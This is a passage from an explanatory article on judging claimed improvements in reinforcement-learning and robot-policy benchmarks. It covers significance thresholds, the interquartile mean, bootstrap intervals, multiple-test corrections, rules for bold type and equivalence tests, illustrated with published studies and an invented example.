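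The published averages determine D but not sₜ. On one LIBERO task group, for example, each policy makes 50 attempts at each of ten tasks. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 475 of the 500 attempts (95.0%) and the new one in 482 (96.4%). If the new policy succeeds wherever the old one did and also on seven of its 25 failures, the outcomes differ on only seven attempts, and Z can be about 2.6, with p = 0.004. If the two policies instead fail on entirely different attempts, the scores are the same but the outcomes differ on 43 attempts, so Z is about 1.1 and p is about 0.14.

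Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated two thresholds for each comparison. A gain below the lower threshold is not significant for any set of outcomes compatible with the published scores, and a gain at or above the upper threshold is significant for every such set. In the example, the lower threshold is three extra successes (0.6 percentage points) and the upper one is 11 (2.2 points). A gain between them is inconclusive.

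They classified claims of a new best result on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Claimed gains that must be significant |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

Part of the difference arises because RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 have fewer published results than LIBERO, so the gaps between successive scores are larger and easier to prove. On LIBERO, the best scores are already close to 100%. If the old policy succeeds in 99% of 500 attempts, only a perfect score guarantees a significant gain.

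The four-fifths of gains on LIBERO and SimplerEnv that the published averages cannot prove may still be real, and the original outcomes might prove some of them. Some papers also tested their policies on separately drawn situations. The thresholds still hold for those, but they are cautious, and a more sensitive test could settle some of the cases they leave open.

The audit is lenient in other respects. A one-sided test halves the p-value when the new method is ahead, so it would reduce the p-value for the invented lead from 0.07 to 0.035. More importantly, the test accounts for random variation between attempts but not between training runs, so a significant result is evidence of a difference between two trained policies rather than between two methods.

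Most of the audited policies learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so the percentages do not apply to Atari or simulated walking. The arithmetic still applies to any benchmark that reports success rates, including benchmarks for language-model agents.

Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks state how large a gain must be to count, and require authors to publish the outcome of every attempt. In the LIBERO example, three extra successes could be enough to show a gain if every outcome were published. With only the averages, it takes at least 11 to guarantee that a gain can be shown.

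## Comparing over many tasks and marking results that do not differ

In the re-run, the invented team led by 350 points on one walking task, with p = 0.25. Many papers compare methods on more tasks, from six control tasks to 57 Atari games. More tasks give more runs, which helps separate a real difference from chance. But researchers then have to decide how to combine the scores, how to correct for many tests and which numbers to print in bold.

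Suppose the team also trains both methods three times on each of four other tasks. It normalises the scores so that 1 is the reference level:

| Task | New method, three runs | Mean | Baseline, three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44, 0.52, 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80, 0.86, 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.17 |
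| 4 | 0.50, 2.40, 3.10 | 2.00 | 1.10, 1.50, 1.60 | 1.40 |

### The interquartile mean

Averaged over the four tasks, the new method scores 0.87 and the baseline 0.72. This lead comes from two very good runs on Task 4, and without that task the averages are almost equal. The median of the task means is 0.69 for the new method and 0.66 for the baseline. The median is less sensitive to outliers, but it depends only on the middle scores, so a method could score zero on nearly half of the tasks without changing its median.

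The interquartile mean (IQM), the mean of the middle half of the scores from all tasks, is a compromise that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. With 12 scores per method, it leaves out the three lowest and the three highest:

| Method | Lowest quarter | Middle half | Highest quarter | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.05, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.44, 0.50, 0.52, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.95, 2.40, 3.10 | 0.61 |
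| Baseline | 0.15, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.80, 0.86, 0.92 | 1.10, 1.50, 1.60 | 0.66 |

The new method leads on the mean and the median but trails on the interquartile mean (IQM). Agarwal and colleagues found that the ranking of Atari methods after 200 million frames also depended on the summary statistic. Two of those methods had normalised scores above 50 on a single game, James Bond, which pulled up their means.

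The IQM can also hide poor results. In the example, it discards every run on Task 3, where the new method does badly. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the optimality gap, which is the average shortfall below a target score such as 1. Scores above the target count as zero shortfall. The gap is 0.43 for the new method and 0.38 for the baseline, and a smaller gap is better.

### The stratified bootstrap

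To put an interval around an IQM, the team can resample its runs as in the bootstrap for a single task, but separately within each task. Every resample then contains three runs of each task. One draw might look like this:

| Task | New method, redrawn | Baseline, redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52, 0.52, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.80, 0.92, 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 |
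| 4 | 0.50, 0.50, 3.10 | 1.10, 1.50, 1.60 |
| IQM | 0.56 | 0.66 |

The difference in this draw is −0.10. Thousands of such draws (Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000) give a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.09, so the data do not show which method has the higher IQM.

Pooling scores across tasks makes the bootstrap usable with few runs. For example, three runs on each of 26 Atari games supply 78 scores (Agarwal and Castro, 2021, *RLiable*). Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals against 200 runs of the Atari method DER. Intervals for a summary over all games were accurate with 5 to 10 runs per game, whereas those for a single game's mean needed at least 20 to 30. With only three runs per game, the pooled intervals were too narrow, so the invented interval probably is too.

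The stratified bootstrap estimates how much the result would vary with new runs on the same tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the Atari games as well as the runs, the confidence intervals became much wider, because some games are far harder than others.

### The probability of improvement

This measure compares every run of one method with every run of the other on the same task and counts how often the new method wins. A tie counts as half a win. With three runs each, there are nine pairs per task:

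| Task | Pairs the new method wins | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| 2 | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| 3 | 0 of 9 | 0% |
| 4 | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Average | | 50% |

The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of the new method beats a run of the baseline on a randomly chosen task. A value of 50% means that each is equally likely to win. If the bootstrap interval for this probability lies entirely above 50%, the improvement is statistically significant. The measure ignores the size of the gain, so a method that is reliably 1% better on every task gets the same value as one that is 100% better.

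Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability that one method beats another on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. Several published improvements were only 50% to 70% likely, and one method had a 40% to 50% chance of beating a method it had been reported to improve on.

### When the earlier paper gives only task means

The IQM, the stratified bootstrap and the probability of improvement all need the score of every run. A copied table offers less:

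| Quantity | Task means only | Means, standard deviations and run counts | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tasks | Yes, without an interval | Yes, with an interval | Yes |
| Median of task means | Yes, without an interval | Yes, without a reliable interval | Yes |
| IQM over runs | No | No | Yes |
| Stratified bootstrap | No | No | Yes |
| Probability of improvement | No | Rough estimate, if scores follow a bell curve | Yes |

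Anyone can calculate an IQM of the task means, but it is a different quantity from the IQM of the runs. For the new method, the IQM is 0.69 over task means and 0.61 over runs. The two should never appear in the same column.

With standard deviations, the mean over M tasks has this standard error, where s is the standard deviation on each task and N the number of runs:

standard error = √(Σ s² / N) / M

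For the new method this gives 0.20, which is larger than its lead of 0.15 in the mean. To estimate the probability of improvement, the team can divide the difference between the means by √(s₁² + s₂²) and look up the result in a table of the normal distribution. On the walking task, 350 / √(600² + 700²) = 0.38, which corresponds to a probability of about 65%.

### A hundred runs of five Atari methods

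To test how much a published ranking over 26 games can depend on luck, Agarwal and colleagues trained five methods for the 100,000-step Atari benchmark, including DER, CURL and SPR, 100 times on each game. With an extra variant of one method and further runs of DER, the study took 18,200 training runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

They then drew smaller sets of runs at random from the 100 and calculated the median score that a paper would have reported from each set. The medians varied widely, and the published ones severely overestimated or underestimated the expected value. The papers had used 5 to 20 runs. For two of the methods, DER and OTR, the larger study suggested the opposite order from the published scores. (CURL's published lead over DER had another cause, its use of the best test during training.)

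Medians needed 50 to 100 runs per game to become stable, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers often assume are enough. Agarwal and colleagues tested SPR against a copy of itself with artificially raised scores. Comparing medians could reliably detect a 25% improvement with 25 runs and a 10% improvement with 100. With no improvement, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

Medians from few runs are also biased. SPR's expected median with three runs differs by 0.05 from its value with 100 runs, while its expected IQM differs by 0.006. For comparison, SPR's average improvement over an earlier method, DrQ(ε), was 0.08. The main argument for the IQM is that it needed far fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

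### Claims on the DeepMind Control Suite

Agarwal and colleagues then examined nine methods that learn simulated control from images. Papers in this area usually report scores on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite after 100,000 and 500,000 steps, and claim an improvement when the mean scores are higher. The papers introducing eight of the nine methods had claimed to beat at least one of the others.

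Agarwal and colleagues had the individual runs for six methods and used the stratified bootstrap for those. For the other three, they calculated studentized intervals from an estimated standard error. They also resampled the scores 200,000 times and ranked all nine methods each time. Most methods did not consistently rank above the ones they were said to beat, and the 95% intervals of most methods overlapped heavily.

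The published runs cannot confirm many of the reported improvements, though some might still show up with more runs. Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that many of the improvements are spurious is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence supports.

### The choice of tasks

More runs do not help if the tasks themselves favour one method. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* tested this with its 57 continuous-control datasets. The researchers drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and checked whether the best algorithm in the subset was also the best overall:

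| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

A subset counted only if the same rival won on both the IQM and the optimality gap. With 25 datasets, the share of subsets that counted fell to about 10%.

The researchers also searched for subsets that favoured particular algorithms. ACT, the overall winner, came first on one subset of 12 datasets, but Decision Transformer came first on a subset of 10 and BCQ on another of 12. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer used 12 datasets, so the choice of datasets can mislead even in an evaluation of normal size, whether or not the choice is deliberate.

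Rankings of methods depend on where the data came from. BCQ did best on datasets from scripted controllers, IQL on those from trained agents, and ACT on human demonstrations. Rankings from two such sources agreed less with each other than rankings from random groups of the same size.

Castro shows the same effect for DQN and Rainbow on Atari. With five runs per game, which method ranks higher can change dramatically depending on the games included. Castro concludes that researchers should pay less attention to aggregate scores and analyse each game separately. This is slightly at odds with the IQM, an aggregate score that Castro helped to propose in 2021, but the two recommendations address different problems. Aggregating reduces the noise from having few runs, while per-game results show where a method gains and loses. A paper that follows both recommendations has to report many comparisons,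 and some will look significant by chance.

### Correcting for many tests

If two methods are equally good on ten tasks, the chance that at least one of ten independent tests gives p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is Bonferroni's correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, compared a method that learns from human ratings with four others on each of six tasks, using five runs per method. They ran four tests per task, so they required p below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125.

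This limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% on each task, but over six independent tasks the chance of at least one could still be as high as 26%. The higher figure matters for a claim such as "better on four of six tasks", which relies on the tests from all six, but not for "better on Walker", which relies only on the Walker tests.

Holm's correction protects as well as Bonferroni's and finds at least as many real differences. For ten tests, it works like this:

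1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by 10, the next by 9, and so on down to 1.
3. If a product is smaller than the adjusted value before it, use that earlier value instead. Cap everything at 1.
4. Call a result significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026), in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, give the raw and adjusted values for all their tests. Their method, R2PO, uses a language model to propose the settings of a small control policy and to revise them after seeing how the policy behaved. The table shows their Welch tests against an earlier method, ProPS, for the best reward each run reached:

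| Task | Raw p | Multiplied by | Product | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | below 0.0001 | 10 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| MountainCar | below 0.0001 | 9 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| Maze | 0.0002 | 8 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Swimmer | 0.0043 | 7 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Pong | 0.0196 | 6 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Nim | 0.0268 | 5 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| InvertedPendulum | 0.0306 | 4 | 0.122 | 0.134 |
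| MountainCarContinuous | 0.0387 | 3 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 0.0862 | 2 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| CartPole | 0.1446 | 1 | 0.145 | 0.172 |

Eight of the ten raw values are below 0.05, but only four results survive the correction.

Abu Hara and colleagues compared R2PO with three baselines on ten tasks, with ten runs per method. They corrected for multiple comparisons, treating the ten tests against each baseline as one group. On the reward averaged over the whole of training, 28 of the 30 comparisons stayed significant. Correcting all 30 together gives the same 28. Bonferroni's correction would have left 24 significant.

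On the best reward, 16 comparisons were significant before the correction and 10 after it. Several baselines eventually found policies about as good as R2PO's, but R2PO found them earlier and kept them, which raises its average reward but not its best reward. "Better on 28 of 30 comparisons" therefore describes average performance during training, and the evidence for a better final policy is weaker.

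### Three rules for bold type

Readers of a large table tend to look at the bold numbers first, so the rule for choosing which results to bold matters almost as much as the statistical tests.

Many papers put only the highest mean in bold. *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (Ha, Lee and Park, 2026) does this when comparing its method, PReFlow, with 13 baselines on 50 tasks from *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent learns from recorded data to reach set goals. After further training in the environment, PReFlow succeeds in 91% of attempts overall, with a 95% interval of 90 to 92. The runner-up, QPILOTS-M, succeeds in 90%, with an interval of 87 to 91. The bold marks PReFlow as the best, although the difference is only about one point, give or take two. The paper also prints the intervals, so readers can see how close the two methods are.

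The highest mean can also come from one lucky run. Abu Hara and colleagues reprint an earlier paper's score for TRPO on InvertedDoublePendulum, 3,609 with a standard error of 4,000. R2PO scored 254 on that task. TRPO's mean is far higher, but one or two extreme runs probably account for nearly all of it.

Another rule marks every score within a fixed percentage of the best, often 5%. A third marks every method that a test cannot distinguish from the best. To see how the rules differ, suppose that the invented walking task had two more competitors, one with very steady results and one with erratic results and only three runs. A cross means that the rule puts the method in bold:

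| Method | Runs | Average return | Standard deviation | p against the best | Highest mean | Within 5% | Within 10% | Not significantly different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 10 | 5,200 | 600 | – | × | × | × | × |
| Baseline, re-run | 10 | 4,850 | 700 | 0.25 | | | × | × |
| Steady rival | 10 | 4,700 | 200 | 0.03 | | | × | |
| Erratic rival | 3 | 4,200 | 1,200 | 0.28 | | | | × |

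The percentage rule is easy to apply to copied scores because it needs only means. But the percentage is arbitrary, and the result depends on where the scale starts. If every episode's score were 5,000 points higher, the differences between the methods would not change, but all four would be within 10% of the best.

The significance rule puts the erratic rival's 4,200 points in bold but not the steady rival's 4,700. The erratic rival gets the mark because its scores vary widely and it has only three runs. With ten runs and the same average and spread, its p-value would be about 0.03 and it would lose the mark. A team could therefore make a weak method look like a joint winner by training it fewer times.

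The same applies to the method at the top. If the new method had only three runs, no test could separate it from the others, and all four would be in bold. Holm's correction also makes it easier for a method to count as being as good as the best, because it makes differences harder to establish. Here it multiplies the steady rival's p-value of 0.03 by 3, so the difference is no longer significant and the steady rival is in bold too.

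### "Not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

The significance rule is flawed because it treats a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence of equality. In an Atari example from Agarwal and colleagues, SPR's improvement over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs. More runs showed that the improvement was real, so a paper that stopped at ten runs and reported "no improvement" would have been wrong.

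Showing that two methods perform equally well requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the team chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. It then tests whether the true difference is above the lower end of the margin and whether it is below the upper end. Both tests have to succeed at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin, because each test uses 5% on one side.

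Suppose the team decides that a difference of less than 240 points, about 5% of the baseline's score, would not persuade anyone to switch methods. For the re-run baseline, the calculation is:

350 ± 1.74 × 292 = about −160 to 860

The 95% interval, from −260 to 960, includes zero, so the team can't say that the methods differ. It also extends far beyond 240, so the team can't say that they are equal either, and the right word for this comparison is "undecided".

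Ten runs could not have shown equality with this margin, because the 90% interval extends about 506 points to either side and would not fit between −240 and 240 even if the two averages were identical. With identical averages, the interval would fit at about 40 runs per method. An 80% chance of it fitting when the methods really are equal would take about 130 runs per method. Proving that two methods are equal often takes more runs than proving that one is better.

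Two methods can also be both significantly different and equivalent. In the earlier example, with 1,000 runs per method and a lead of 60 points, p was about 0.04. The 90% interval for the lead is roughly 12 to 108 points, well inside the margin, so the new method is better by an amount too small to matter.

Like Welch's test, an equivalence test works on published means and spreads. Abu Hara and colleagues call R2PO "statistically tied" with SAC on MountainCarContinuous, where R2PO scores 81.61 ± 5.18 and SAC scores 82.33 ± 2.57 out of a maximum of 100. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −4.0 to 2.5, so the two methods are equivalent within a margin of 5 points. "Tied" is therefore a fair description, although the paper set no margin in advance.

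### A model results table

The caption of a results table should give the source, budget, number of runs, spread and marking rule, because readers often copy numbers without reading the text. Ha and colleagues explain their intervals and bold type in the caption, but give the training budget and the eight runs per task in the main text. Abu Hara and colleagues put nearly everything in the caption of their comparison with published ProPS scores, including that the copied runs had 8,000 episodes and theirs 4,000, that the language models were different, and that they switched to standard errors to match the earlier paper.

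The invented team's table for the walking task could look like this:

| Method | Source | Environment steps | Runs | Average return | New method's lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | own runs | 1 million | 10 | 5,200 ± 600 | – | – |
| Baseline | re-run, original code | 1 million | 10 | 4,850 ± 700 | 350 (−260 to 960) | undecided |
| Baseline † | read from a plot | 1 million | 5 | ≈ 4,750 | ≈ 450 (p at least 0.11) | undecided |
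| Baseline | re-run, original code | 3 million | 5 | 5,650 ± 500 | – | not compared |
| Baseline ‡ | copied from a table | 3 million | 5 | 5,800 ± 450 | – | not compared |

Its caption could read:

> The table shows average return on the simulated walking task. For our own runs and re-runs, each score is the average of 100 test episodes at the end of training, and ± is the standard deviation between runs. We tried 25 configurations of each method at 1 million steps and used new seeds for the final runs. Brackets give 95% intervals from Welch's test. Bold marks a method significantly better than every other method with the same number of steps (p < 0.05 after Holm's correction). "Equal" means that the 90% interval for the difference lies within ± 240 points, and "Undecided" means that neither condition holds. † Two people read this value from the original paper's learning curve, and we added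 150 points to correct for smoothing. The reading error is about ± 90 points. The paper does not define its shaded band, so we report the lowest p-value for any likely meaning. ‡ The original paper does not define its ± or state whether it reports final or best scores.

This table correctly has no numbers in bold. If the paper also covers the four other tasks, a second table can give each method's IQM with its bootstrap interval, next to the task means. The team should also publish the final score of every run. Agarwal and colleagues did this for their Atari study, so anyone who proposes a new method for that benchmark can calculate any of these measures without retraining the five baselines.
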